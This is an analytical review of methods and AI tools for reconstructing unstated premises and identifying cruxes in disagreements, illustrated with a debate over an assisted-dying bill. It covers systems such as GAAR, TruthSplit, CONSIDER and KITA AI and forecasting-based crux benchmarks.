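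Analysts often follow the principle of charity and choose the most reasonable candidate for the missing premise. *Enthymemes from Reconstruction to Understanding* (2010) reports that the most popular rule is to repair the argument's apparent defect with as little change as possible, but rejects this rule. Charity helps prevent the straw man fallacy, which is attacking a weaker argument than the one someone made. *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises* (Macagno and Damele, 2013) connects that fallacy to what speakers take for granted.

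Charity helps an analyst judge how strong the case against the bill could be, but it is less reliable for finding out what Ben thinks. A charitable analyst would probably give him the balancing premise, since the absolute one looks extreme. Applied to every law, the absolute premise would rule out even laws that let patients refuse life-saving treatment, because a relative could pressure someone into refusing. But Ben may still hold an absolute view about assisted dying. Govier notes that some critics find it arrogant to presume to know an opponent's best argument. What seems reasonable also depends on the analyst's own values, so a charitable Ana could give Ben a premise that suits her.

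### What counts as a correct premise?

A test of an added premise can measure three different things:

- **Completion:** does the conclusion follow once we add the premise?
- **Plausibility:** do readers, or a model acting as a judge, find it a sensible reading?
- **Belief:** does the speaker actually hold it?

With the factual claims filled in, all three of Ben's candidate premises pass the completion test. Readers might well find the balancing premise the most plausible, but only the test of belief shows whether the tool has found a premise that could be Ben's crux.

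### GAAR and the Arguinas dataset

The most thorough recent system is GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), which Ryu, Chu and colleagues present in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026). They developed it from an earlier engine that reconstructs comments in peer reviews of AI papers. *ReviewScore* (2025) reports that all of the earlier engine's reconstructions were valid and that they averaged 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, but also that the premises added to make them valid were often trivially true.

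GAAR works in six stages:

1. A language model looks for fallacies, because a fallacious argument may need a different kind of reconstruction.
2. The model writes out the premises and conclusion, including unstated premises.
3. It translates them into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "everything that is P is also M".
4. A program called a SAT solver checks whether the conclusion follows and deletes any premise that no proof uses.
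5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A model acting as a judge checks whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises.

If the argument fails the check in stage 4 or 6, it goes back to stage 2 with feedback.

Ryu and colleagues illustrate this with an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. In its first attempt, GAAR added the premise that if two practices both do this and we allow one, we should allow the other. This made the argument valid, but the judge rejected the premise as too general because it would also cover abstinence.

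GAAR's second attempt added a narrower premise: if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. The judge accepted it. This premise avoids attributing views to the speaker that they didn't express, but it is little more than the associated conditional, the claim that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. An opponent will reject it, but it doesn't show their reason, which might be that abortion ends a life that has already begun.

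GAAR had also labelled the argument a "false equivalence" before reconstructing it. The two sides dispute whether contraception and abortion are morally equivalent, so a tool for value disagreements shouldn't decide that at the start.

#### How good are the reconstructions?

Ryu and colleagues measured validity and faithfulness. All of GAAR's reconstructions were valid, as expected, because it keeps revising them until they pass. When the researchers simply asked models for a reconstruction, 80.8% of GPT-5.2's were valid at its highest reasoning setting, and 59.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were valid without extended reasoning. A human expert checked 209 of the translations into logic and found 207 correct, so the validity scores are probably trustworthy.

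Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran GAAR, judged faithfulness by choosing the better of two reconstructions. Excluding ties, GAAR beat the older engine in 78.6% of comparisons but beat GPT-5.2 in only 51.2%. The small lead over GPT-5.2 means little, because the same model ran GAAR and judged the results, and a human expert thought about one in ten of its decisions were wrong. GAAR's advantage is that it made a cheaper model about as faithful as an expensive one while guaranteeing validity.

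When the researchers removed the feedback on faithfulness, the reconstructions won only 25.3% of comparisons with the full system. Walton's 60 argument schemes helped less than one might expect. A version of GAAR that used them won 46.5% of comparisons with the standard version, which uses only four broad types of argument.

Ryu and colleagues also ran GAAR with 13 set-ups of seven models on 15% of their test arguments. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won the knockout tournament, beating GPT-5 in the final with 70% of the decided comparisons. In a second round among five finalists, it was rated 1131 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 976, which means GPT-5.2 should win about 71% of the decided comparisons between them. But GPT-5.2 cost more than four times as much, so the researchers chose Claude to build their dataset.

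These comparisons mostly measure how plausible another model finds the added premises. A language model wrote many of the arguments, and nobody asked the people who wrote the rest whether they believed those premises.

#### How much do arguments leave out?

The Arguinas dataset contains 3,175 arguments with an average of 8.15 premises each. On average, 40.94% of an argument's premises are implicit. The share is highest, at 52%, for short arguments from the 2010 edition of a debating handbook, and lower for arguments written by language models.

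GAAR adds conditionals to make arguments valid, and these count as implicit premises. A method that didn't require validity would find fewer, so the two-fifths figure doesn't mean that people leave that share of their beliefs unstated.

Two arguments about animal testing in the dataset show what this means for cruxes. One side argues that animal experiments have led to medical breakthroughs, and its reconstruction includes the premise "If animal experimentation saves human lives, then we should not ban all animal testing." The other side's reconstruction includes the claim that vivisection is morally wrong if it exploits and tortures innocent animals that can feel pain and fear.

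Both conditionals are value premises, and GAAR was right to make them explicit. But they don't show whether the two sides disagree about the moral status of animals, about whether any benefit can justify torture, or about how much benefit is enough. A tool that compared the two reconstructions would still have to work out which disagreement behind the conditionals is the crux.

### Checking generated premises with logic

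Feng and Hunter, two computer scientists at University College London, published two tests of a different system in 2026. It uses the language model DeepSeek v3.2 to write the missing premises, then translates everything into simple logic. To allow for differences in wording, it treats phrases as equivalent if their meanings are similar enough, such as "tiger walking" and "tiger moving". This makes the logic less strict. If such a system treated "killing" as a match for "letting die", it could erase the whole disagreement about assisted dying.

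In the March paper, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, DeepSeek saw a premise and a claim and wrote chains of one, two or three statements to connect them. It also wrote unhelpful chains that led away from the claim. The researchers used one dataset of everyday stories, ANLI, and one of arguments, ARCT. For 250 helpful cases from each, this is how often the system found that the claim followed:

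| Premises added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The dataset's own premises hardly helped, although they are the official right answers. DeepSeek's longer chains helped much more, probably in part because they spelled out steps in words the system could match. Length alone didn't explain their success. The system's best F1 score for recognising unhelpful chains about the arguments also rose slightly, from 0.67 with the dataset's premises to 0.72 with three generated statements.

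Feng and Hunter acknowledge that this completion test involves classifying fixed candidates, not generating premises without restrictions. The test also measures their logical checker more than it measures what language models can do. When Ryu and colleagues trained two small models to choose between the correct and incorrect premises in the same set of arguments, the models were right 90.8% and 92.6% of the time.

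Even the correct answers may not be what the speaker believed. In one example, someone argues that comment sections haven't failed, because comments add a lot to an article and are enjoyable to read. The missing premise marked correct is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work. That is better than the alternative, that they always distract the person from work, but someone who thinks comments improve an article needn't see them as a distraction at all.

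The August paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, used 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, with equal numbers of supporting, contradicting and unrelated pairs. Guessing would be about 33% accurate. The system's accuracy was about 43% with no added premises, 51% with one and 55.5% with a chain of four. Adding a fifth lowered accuracy slightly.

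These scores are hard to interpret because DeepSeek was given the relation in each pair (supporting or contradicting) before it wrote the premises. It wrote none for unrelated pairs. The test therefore shows whether DeepSeek can justify a relation it was given. With Ana and Ben, a tool would often have to work out the relation and the premise together.

Longer chains generally scored higher, but an example from the paper shows that they can also change the argument. The stated premise is that landfills smell, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle waste. DeepSeek's single added premise was that odour is a negative environmental impact. Its longer chain was that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. Someone who just hates the smell could accept the first version and have no opinion about the second.

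### Do people agree about what is missing?

Pastor and Oostdijk's corpus tests how far human readers agree. Five annotators worked on 1,482 tweets, and at least three read each one. They decided whether the tweet left out a controversial premise or conclusion, and then wrote out the whole argument. The reconstruction had to follow a recognisable scheme, and the conclusion had to follow from the premises. Most annotators found more than two hours of this a day excruciating, which is a good reason to want to automate it.

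In a majority vote, the annotators and two people who reviewed the annotations judged that 29.6% of the tweets were missing a premise and 4.3% a conclusion. The researchers measured agreement among the original annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for larger groups. Alpha was 0.516 for whether anything was missing, and 0.453 when annotators also had to say whether it was a premise or a conclusion. The second figure ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, mostly because some groups of annotators interpreted tweets more similarly than others.

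This agreement is only about *whether* something is missing, and annotators could choose the same label for different reasons. One tweet expressed outrage that an unnamed body had used false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator added the premise that using false data is outrageous and demands action. Another added that manipulating data while suppressing research serves an agenda of control. A third thought nothing was missing. With the first premise, the tweet is a complaint about honesty, and with the second, it is a claim about a political plot. Someone replying to it would need to know which reading was right.

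Pastor and Oostdijk make clear that their rules can establish that a reconstruction is *complete*, meaning that the conclusion follows, but that it may still misread the text. Their agreement scores are closer to a test of plausibility, since they measure how similarly readers interpret a tweet, but the annotators could not check what its author believed.

Models trained on the corpus also have trouble with this ambiguity. In their October 2026 follow-up, Pastor and Oostdijk found that F1 for detecting a missing part stayed around 0.67 however much data or extra information they used. The models reliably recognised tweets with nothing missing but were rarely confident about tweets with a gap. These models were fairly small and the newest ones may do better, but even a stronger model can't determine Ben's premise from one sentence that fits three different premises.

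### Asking the speaker

None of these studies tested whether people believed the premises supplied for them. A tool that is talking to Ben could ask him, but it would have to ask carefully. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a language model's arguments for or against an answer to a commonsense question significantly changed how plausible people thought the answer was. If a tool shows Ben a well-written premise and explains why it makes sense of his view, he may agree with it even if he had never thought it before.

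It would be better to start with cases on which the candidate premises lead to different verdicts. Ben's other argument, (d), that intentionally ending a life is always wrong, belongs on the list too:

| If Ben's view rests on | Safeguards miss one pressured patient a year | Safeguards catch everyone, but many patients feel pressure | No patient feels pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute premise | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
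| The balancing premise | Probably supports | Probably supports | Supports |
| The exposure premise | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |
| Argument (d) | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |

Three questions would distinguish all four possibilities, if Ben can accept each case as described and has only one of these reasons. The tool could then show him the premise that fits his answers and let him correct the wording. If his answers fit none of the rows, he may hold a premise that nobody has thought of, or he may be weighing pressure against other things without any general rule. The tool should ask him about more cases before it attributes a premise to him.

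## How do current AI tools look for cruxes?

Most current tools look for points on which people differ, which is easier than finding which of those points would change anyone's mind. Talk to the City sorts comments from a crowd, TruthSplit compares political worldviews, CONSIDER gives its user a model-written opponent, and KITA AI runs debates between simulated stakeholders. The Double Crux Bot does look for double cruxes, but its developers warned that it was less useful for disagreements about values, and they no longer maintain it.

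### Finding a statement that splits a group

Talk to the City is an open-source tool for organisations, such as unions and governments, that want to know what their members or citizens think. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) explains the tool's design. A user uploads answers to an open-ended question, such as how to improve working conditions. A language model extracts claims, links them to quotes, and groups similar claims into topics and subtopics. Processing about 100 paragraph-long answers usually costs less than $10.

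In a case study of interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, about 26 of the 529 extracted claims were inaccurate or in the wrong category, and reviewers removed about 15 of them. This error rate is low, but it doesn't include claims the model missed.

According to the process card, the tool also suggests "potential cruxes". *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype of this step. For each subtopic, the model receives each participant's claims and writes a new statement that would best split the participants into those who would agree and those who would disagree. It then assigns people to the two groups and explains its choice.

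Statement (c), that safeguards reliably catch pressure, splits Ana and Ben perfectly, but it isn't a crux for either of them because each has another reason that would be enough on its own. So although a double crux always splits a pair, a statement that splits a pair may not be a crux for anyone.

A search for controversial statements would also miss any crux that everyone accepts, such as Ana and Ben's shared belief that some patients would come under pressure.

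In larger groups, the prototype's preference for an even split causes another problem. If 90 of 100 people support a law, any statement that splits the group 50–50 has at least 40 of the law's supporters on each side, so it can't be what separates supporters from opponents.

The model also lacks the information it would need to do better. It receives claims about one subtopic at a time, and its instructions don't cover anyone's overall verdict or what would change that verdict. Somebody would have to ask the participants for this information, but the AI Objectives Institute lists the lack of back-and-forth between participants as a deliberate limitation of the tool.

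#### The controversy matrix

The prototype then compares every pair of crux statements in a "controversy matrix". A speaker adds 0 to a pair's score if they agree with both statements or disagree with both, 1 if they agree with only one, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown. The highest scores are meant to show where speakers' opinions diverge most. With four speakers, however, the rule gives these totals:

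| Pair of statements | Total score |
|---|---|
| Two speakers agree with both, and two disagree with both | 0 |
| Nobody has expressed a view on one of the statements | 2 |
| All four agree with the first and disagree with the second | 4 |

The matrix measures how often individuals answer two statements differently. That could help identify duplicates, which should have low scores, but it doesn't measure controversy between people. The top score goes to a pair on which the speakers don't disagree with each other at all, while two statements that both split the group in half can score zero. The prototype's simpler view, which counts how many speakers agree and disagree with each statement, is a better guide to controversy.

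The developers tried the method on seven to ten essays about the future of AI and extracted 64 cruxes over six runs. One crux, "The potential benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks", nearly restates the whole debate. Others were near-duplicates, and some subtopics had two speakers or fewer. In one run, the investor Marc Andreessen and the more cautious Vitalik Buterin never appeared on opposite sides, which surprised the developers. The model also attributed a view to one writer who was only reporting it.

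It is unclear whether the current version of the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* looks for cruxes. The project's code page describes a tool that sorts claims into topics and subtopics, and doesn't mention cruxes. The crux step was originally an optional addition.

### Asking two people in a live chat

The Double Crux Bot could ask people directly. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* describes it as a GPT-based facilitator for two people on Slack or Discord, developed during a 2023 residency run by Epistea. The two start a session by typing a command with their names. The bot helps them spell out their reasoning and look for a crux, but it doesn't let them negotiate a solution. Its design draws heavily on the facilitator's questions in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*.

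The bot's instructions describe a crux as something that would lead each person to "meaningfully update" their belief, either by reversing it or by greatly changing their confidence in it. Because a large change in confidence is enough, the bot could report a crux for Ben that would still leave him opposed to the law.

In the announcement's example, two colleagues disagree about adopting a code of conduct. One thinks a code could be counterproductive if nobody enforces it well, while the other thinks it would improve the culture even without enforcement. The suggested double crux is whether such codes require enforcement.

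This may be right, but it assumes that their organisation would enforce the code badly, which neither colleague has said. If the supporter expects good enforcement, learning that codes need it wouldn't change their mind. A facilitator can find out what the supporter expects by asking one more question, but a tool that only has a transcript has to guess.

The developers recommend the bot for people trying to build something together, and say it is less useful for conflicting interests, personal ethics and values, or very technical or abstract topics. One reader thought this warning contradicted the code-of-conduct example. A developer replied that both colleagues in the example want a better workplace and disagree only about how to achieve it, while the warning applies to cases where, for instance, one of them doesn't care about a safe workplace.

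On that reading, the bot would suit only part of Ana and Ben's disagreement. It could help them discuss safeguards, since they both want to protect frightened patients, but (d) is not a view about how to reach a goal they share.

The developers released the bot as a beta to find out whether it was useful, and the announcement includes no results. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025, but the code is still available.

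### Comparing typical worldviews

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need Ana or Ben to take part. It profiles six worldviews: Libertarian, Religious-Conservative, Ecological Social-Democrat, Populist-Nationalist, Communist and Neo-Reactionary. Each profile lists weighted values, definitions of contested terms, principles, "red lines" and a rule for making decisions. It also scores the worldview on 16 ideological dimensions.

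A user enters an argument and picks up to three worldviews. The tool then works through these steps:

1. It extracts the claims, the stated premises and the unstated assumptions.
2. A smaller language model checks whether the premises support the claim, whether the claim fits each worldview's principles, and how far the worldviews agree about it.
3. The tool finds the concepts in each profile that are most relevant to the claim. For example, freedom means the absence of coercion in the Libertarian profile and the capability to flourish in the Social-Democrat one.
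4. A large language model writes each worldview's response, including a position (support, oppose or conditional), a chain of reasoning from its values to that position, and its main assumptions and concerns.
5. A language model compares the responses and sorts the differences into four kinds.

The four kinds would be useful for Ana and Ben too:

| Kind of difference | What it means | Possible example in the assisted dying dispute |
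|---|---|---|
| Value conflict | The two sides appeal to competing values | One side appeals to autonomy, the other to the sanctity of life |
| Definition difference | They use the same term in different ways | They disagree about whether feeling like a burden counts as pressure |
| Assumption gap | They rely on different factual or moral assumptions | Only one side assumes that doctors can recognise pressure |
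| Priority difference | They share values but rank them differently | Both care about choice and protection, but put different ones first |

TruthSplit gives every worldview the same stated premises, and Stieger and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to values and other normative starting points. But the responses can still rest on different unstated factual assumptions. For example, one response to Ben's argument about pressure might rest on the assumption that doctors would notice it, and another on the assumption that they wouldn't. Their verdicts would then differ partly because of a factual disagreement. The "assumption gap" label could reveal this, but only if the model detects the gap.

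The tool also shows where two chains of reasoning from values to conclusion diverge. The first point of divergence may not be a crux, because another part of the profile might lead to the same conclusion anyway. Since the profiles are editable files, a developer could test this by changing one value and rerunning the analysis to see whether the position changes. This would take several runs, because the model's answer might also change by chance. Stieger and colleagues don't report trying this test.

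#### What the evaluation measured

Three philosophy students served as experts, and 52 people from other academic backgrounds took part in a broader study. The experts rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use. They gave an average rating of 4.33 for how well they understood the analysis of differences, compared with 4.07 in the broader group. Participants rated the tool's extraction of claims lower, at 6.67 out of 10, although Stieger and colleagues put the accuracy of the better extraction method at over 95%.

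These ratings show that people found the explanations clear, but not that the explanations were right. The researchers say they left correctness for future work. All the participants described themselves as politically centrist and none of the six profiles is centrist, so few participants could object that a profile misrepresented their own view.

The experts checked the profiles' scores by rating how important each of the 16 dimensions was to each worldview. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with TruthSplit's scores, so one set of numbers accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. The experts also disagreed with each other by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases. The low correlation may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of scoring a worldview as to errors in TruthSplit's profiles.

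### Arguing with a model-written opponent

In CONSIDER, one side of the disagreement is a real person and the other is a language model. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues based the design on John Stuart Mill's argument that people benefit from engaging with opposing views even when those views are wrong, because doing so helps them understand their own. The prototype uses separate copies of Llama 3 for different stages.

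First, the user picks a topic from a list that includes abortion and immigration, and narrows it to something concrete. If assisted dying were on the list, Ben might choose the current bill. The tool then asks for his core belief, how strongly he holds it, and his reasons. It writes a summary for him to confirm or correct, so he can catch a premise he doesn't hold before the tool relies on it.

A second model uses the summary to write an opposing profile, with values, non-negotiable commitments, specific claims and a main reason for rejecting Ben's view. It does this before the debate because a model that made up its position along the way might drift towards Ben's views or just argue the opposite of whatever he said.

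During the conversation, the opponent gives reasons based on its profile and asks about Ben's. It also tries to separate disputes about what causes what from disputes about which moral commitments should come first. It can't search for evidence, so it is instructed to be curious about factual claims and explore what would follow if they were true. This limitation could help it find cruxes. Asking Ben "If the panel did catch every case of pressure, what would you think of the bill?" is more informative than arguing with him about how good the panel is.

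Finally, other models analyse the transcript and list points of agreement and disagreement, along with possible common ground that the conversation didn't reach. They also assess how strongly values such as autonomy and fairness featured, and how much the user acknowledged uncertainty. None of these measures tests whether a point is a crux. For example, Ben might mention autonomy often because his opponent keeps bringing it up.

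Hohnen-Ford and colleagues didn't want to measure success by how far people moved towards the middle of a scale. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but they may just be tired or deferring to the AI. If CONSIDER works as intended, Ben could finish just as opposed to the bill but better able to explain why.

Sixteen experts tried the CONSIDER prototype in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might treat the conversation as a contest to win, or harden their views when they feel attacked. They might also gradually adopt the tool's wording for their own values, which would make asking them to confirm its summaries a weaker check. No study has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values.

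Even if it does, it can identify only one side of a double crux. The opponent might support the bill only because of autonomy, whereas Ana also relies on the safeguards. Ben could learn exactly where he and the model disagree and still be wrong about why Ana supports the bill.

### Debates between simulated stakeholders

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in place of the people on both sides of a disagreement. It is designed for policymakers who want to understand a conflict before choosing a policy. A model proposes a list of people the policy would affect and gives each a demographic background and a value system. For assisted dying, the list might include a terminally ill patient, a hospice doctor and a disability campaigner.

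The simulated stakeholders then make proposals in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's format, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the "warrant" that connects the two. This separation matters for value disagreements because people often leave the warrant unstated. Each objection must include a quote from the argument it targets, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The system builds a graph of the arguments and uses Dung's approach to determine which proposals survive.

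If the stakeholders still disagree at the end, KITA AI reports the disagreement as a finding, with the reasons for each position and an assessment of each position under several value systems. Many earlier systems in which models debate each other settle such differences by majority vote, and the Habermas Machine, another AI system for deliberation, drafts statements meant to win broad agreement. Reporting the disagreement is more useful for finding cruxes because it preserves where the positions differ.

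One could also calculate cruxes from the graph by removing one argument at a time and checking which proposals survive, though Mayoral-Macau and colleagues don't describe doing this. The results would depend heavily on the rule about unanswered objections. If no model's output included safeguards, the worry about pressure would count as conceded, even though Ana would have answered it immediately.

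Simulated groups also may not disagree the way real ones do. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) found much less variety of opinion in discussions between models than in real social discussions. In one example about universal basic income, the models began with detailed positions and ended with a consensus that left out concrete evidence and conditions. Conditions such as "I'd support it if a judge reviewed every case" would often contain a crux.

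*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task (2026)* found the opposite problem on an ethical question. The study used models to replay discussions that people had already had. On a logic puzzle with a correct answer, the models agreed too much. But when they replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, they stuck to their assigned opinions more than the students had stuck to theirs. The classroom part involved only 20 people, and the paper presents it as purely descriptive. Still, if KITA AI's stakeholders fail to agree, the cause could be the conflict between their values or the way the model plays its roles.

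The paper describes a way to test the system on past policy debates but reports no results. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that nobody should treat the system's debates as public consultation, and that experts should interpret the reasons it gives.

### Real participants or typical worldviews?

The tools differ most in whose views they analyse and whether they find out what would change those views:

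| Tool | Whose views it analyses | What it reports | Does it ask what would change someone's mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the City (crux prototype) | People who commented | Statements that split the group | No |
| Double Crux Bot | Two people in a chat | A claim that would move both | Yes |
| TruthSplit | Up to three of six written worldviews | Four kinds of difference | No |
| CONSIDER | One user and a model-written opponent | Agreements, disagreements and the values involved | Not as a fixed step |
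| KITA AI | Simulated stakeholders | Surviving proposals and remaining disagreements | No |

Typical worldviews can represent people who aren't in the room, and they aren't affected by fatigue or social pressure. They may also suggest premises that Ana and Ben haven't stated. A Religious-Conservative profile would probably include the sanctity of life from the start, while Ben might argue about safeguards for an hour before mentioning it.

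But a profile can easily be wrong about an individual. Ben could believe (d) without being religious, or agree with the Social-Democrat profile about almost everything except assisted dying. Another reason for caution is that Van der Meer and colleagues' Reddit study found little link between people's general value profiles and their disagreements. There is also no person behind a worldview who can say whether a reconstruction of it is faithful.

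A tool that models real participants can make that check, but it may not do so. Talk to the City's prototype uses what real people wrote to predict whether they would agree with a new statement, without asking them. A better design would use typical worldviews to generate a wide range of possible premises, ask Ana and Ben whether they accept the relevant ones, and discard any they reject before testing whether the rest are cruxes.

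## When a crux can be checked, do models name the right one?

The direct tests of whether models can find cruxes use factual questions, such as who will win a basketball game, because researchers can check a proposed crux against a set of forecasts, a market price or a known answer. There seems to be no comparable test on moral questions. The factual tests are still relevant to Ana and Ben's disagreement for two reasons. Argument (c), that safeguards reliably catch pressure, is a factual claim. Also, if a model can't predict what a forecast depends on, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better at predicting what Ben's view of killing depends on.

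### Predicting the cruxes of a forecast

The easiest way to look for cruxes is to describe a question to a model and ask it to name them. To test this, Reber and colleagues had models forecast the same event many times. They defined a crux as a factual question on which the forecasts differed and whose answer might have changed their conclusions. Then they checked whether a model could name those questions in advance.

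Their main test used 59 games from the 2026 US college basketball tournament. Before the tournament began, a model wrote three scouting reports on each team, each from a different analyst's perspective. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, then forecast each game nine times, reading a different pair of reports each time. It also listed the facts on which the forecasts differed, for all 36 pairs of forecasts. This included pairs that picked the same winner, since one forecast might favour a team for its careful passing and another for its rebounding. Separately, GPT-5.4-nano read all six reports on a game and predicted where the forecasts would disagree, without seeing any of them.

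For Iowa State's game against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One of the cruxes in the actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March, meaning that the other team lost the ball 23 times before it could shoot.

The second test used 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. GPT-5-nano made about 30 forecasts of each event, running its own web searches every time, and the larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question text alone. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy, one crux GPT-5.4 predicted was whether the company would keep enough cash. The bankruptcy of Spirit, a rival budget airline, also came up in the forecasts.

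#### Measuring the overlap

Two lists can contain the same crux in different words, so Reber and colleagues used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match, to check whether settling one crux would necessarily settle the other. They took 25 cruxes from each list, grouped the equivalent ones into clusters, and calculated the share of clusters that contained cruxes from both lists.

This share means little by itself. A crux that matches nothing sits alone in its cluster, which can never be shared, while a huge cluster will almost always contain cruxes from both lists. The researchers needed to know what overlap to expect if the lists were interchangeable, so they kept the clusters fixed and shuffled the labels "predicted" and "found" among the 50 cruxes. The chance that a cluster of c cruxes gets both labels is

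1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The chance is 0 for a cluster of one, 51% for a cluster of two and 95% for a cluster of five. The average over all clusters is the baseline. It is higher for Metaculus because the 50 cruxes there fell into only about five clusters per event, compared with about 20 per basketball game.

| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: baseline |
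|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Taken from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Reber and colleagues describe this as worse than a random shuffle, but random guesses about basketball would not have done better than the predictions. The shuffle starts from a pool that already includes the real cruxes, so it measures how similar two samples from that pool would be. An overlap far below that baseline means the predicted and real cruxes are mostly about different things.

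Vagueness in the predicted cruxes doesn't seem to explain the low overlap. Only 32% of them stated a specific value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91% of the cruxes from the forecasts. But when the prompt asked for specific values, 97% of the predicted cruxes included one, and the overlap was still about 17%, the same as in a rerun of the original prompt that day. Variety among the forecasts' cruxes doesn't seem to explain it either, because two random halves of that list overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and actual lists did.

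The gap also appeared with three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss families. Models were at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts, so asking a model to introspect about what its answer will depend on helps very little.

#### What one forecast recovers

Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast works much better than predicting them. The researchers first removed any crux that came from a pair including that forecast, so that the forecast couldn't match itself. On Metaculus, the cruxes from one forecast were indistinguishable from a random sample of the rest, and in the basketball games they came close.

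But a single forecast gives only about 12 cruxes per game, which covered only 28.6% of the cruxes from the other forecasts. Five of the nine forecasts found 61% of the distinct cruxes and seven found 83%, and the total was still rising at nine. For the Metaculus events, the number of distinct cruxes seemed to level off at about five per event. Once the forecasts exist, comparing all the pairs for a game costs an estimated six to eight cents, so price is a poor reason to use only one forecast.

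#### Would these cruxes change the forecast?

The biggest limitation for our purposes is that nobody changed the answer to a crux and reran the forecast. Two forecasts may disagree on a point that affects neither conclusion. For example, few forecasts of a tournament game would probably flip if Iowa State had forced 15 turnovers on 7 March instead of 23. The overlap counts every crux equally, so it can't show whether the predictions missed the important cruxes or only the trivial ones.

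Some of the basketball cruxes may also come from how the reports were written. If one report mentions the 23 turnovers and another leaves them out, two forecasts can differ on the turnovers without any real difference in judgment. In the Metaculus test, GPT-5.4 never saw the web pages behind the forecasts, so it could hardly have predicted a crux about news it didn't have.

The matching is uncertain too. The researchers chose the reranker's instructions by checking them against another language model's labels for 2,000 pairs of cruxes, with no human labels. That model labeled only 34 pairs as equivalent, and just three of those contained one crux from each list, the kind of match that determines the overlap. The models that made the forecasts were mostly small, and a second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten percentage points. The size of the result therefore looks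 uncertain, though its direction looks solid.

### Scoring a crux by its value of information

*Value of information* measures how much a crux matters. It is the amount by which someone can expect their uncertainty about a question to fall when they learn the answer to the crux. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, a standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

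which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If the crux has probability q of coming out "yes", and the two possible answers would move p to p₁ or p₀, then

value of information = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)]

Suppose a prediction market gives the assisted dying bill a 50% chance of becoming law. A minister will soon announce whether the government backs it. A yes would raise the chance to 80%, a no would lower it to 20%, and both are equally likely. Either answer would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the value of information is 0.28 bits. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a scandal that would certainly kill the bill. Finding out whether there is a scandal is worth only 0.01 bits, because there probably isn't one.

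The scandal would be a crux in the sense used so far, since it would reverse the conclusion. Value of information is a different measure that also depends on how likely the reversal is. If Ben is almost certain that the safeguards can't work, research on them has little value by his own estimate, even if proof that they worked would change his mind.

#### Cruxes that move a market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) used this measure to test eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, a model received up to ten recent news articles and proposed one crux that should be settled within a given window of up to 30 days. Another model then searched the news to determine whether and when the answer became known. People who checked a sample agreed with its findings 92.6% of the time.

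A market only shows what happened after the actual answer, so nobody can calculate the value of information of a single crux from its price. Instead, the researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before the answer (p) with the average in the 24 hours after it (p′):

score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′) / (1 − p)]

If market prices are well calibrated and the price change reflects the crux, the average score over many cruxes estimates their average value of information. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero, so models couldn't gain by being vague.

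Prices move all the time, so the benchmark includes a random baseline, which is the average score for an hour picked at random from the window. It also includes a hindsight oracle, which always picks the hour with the highest score.

| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Five weaker or older models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
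| Random baseline | 0.007 |
| Hindsight oracle | 0.129 |

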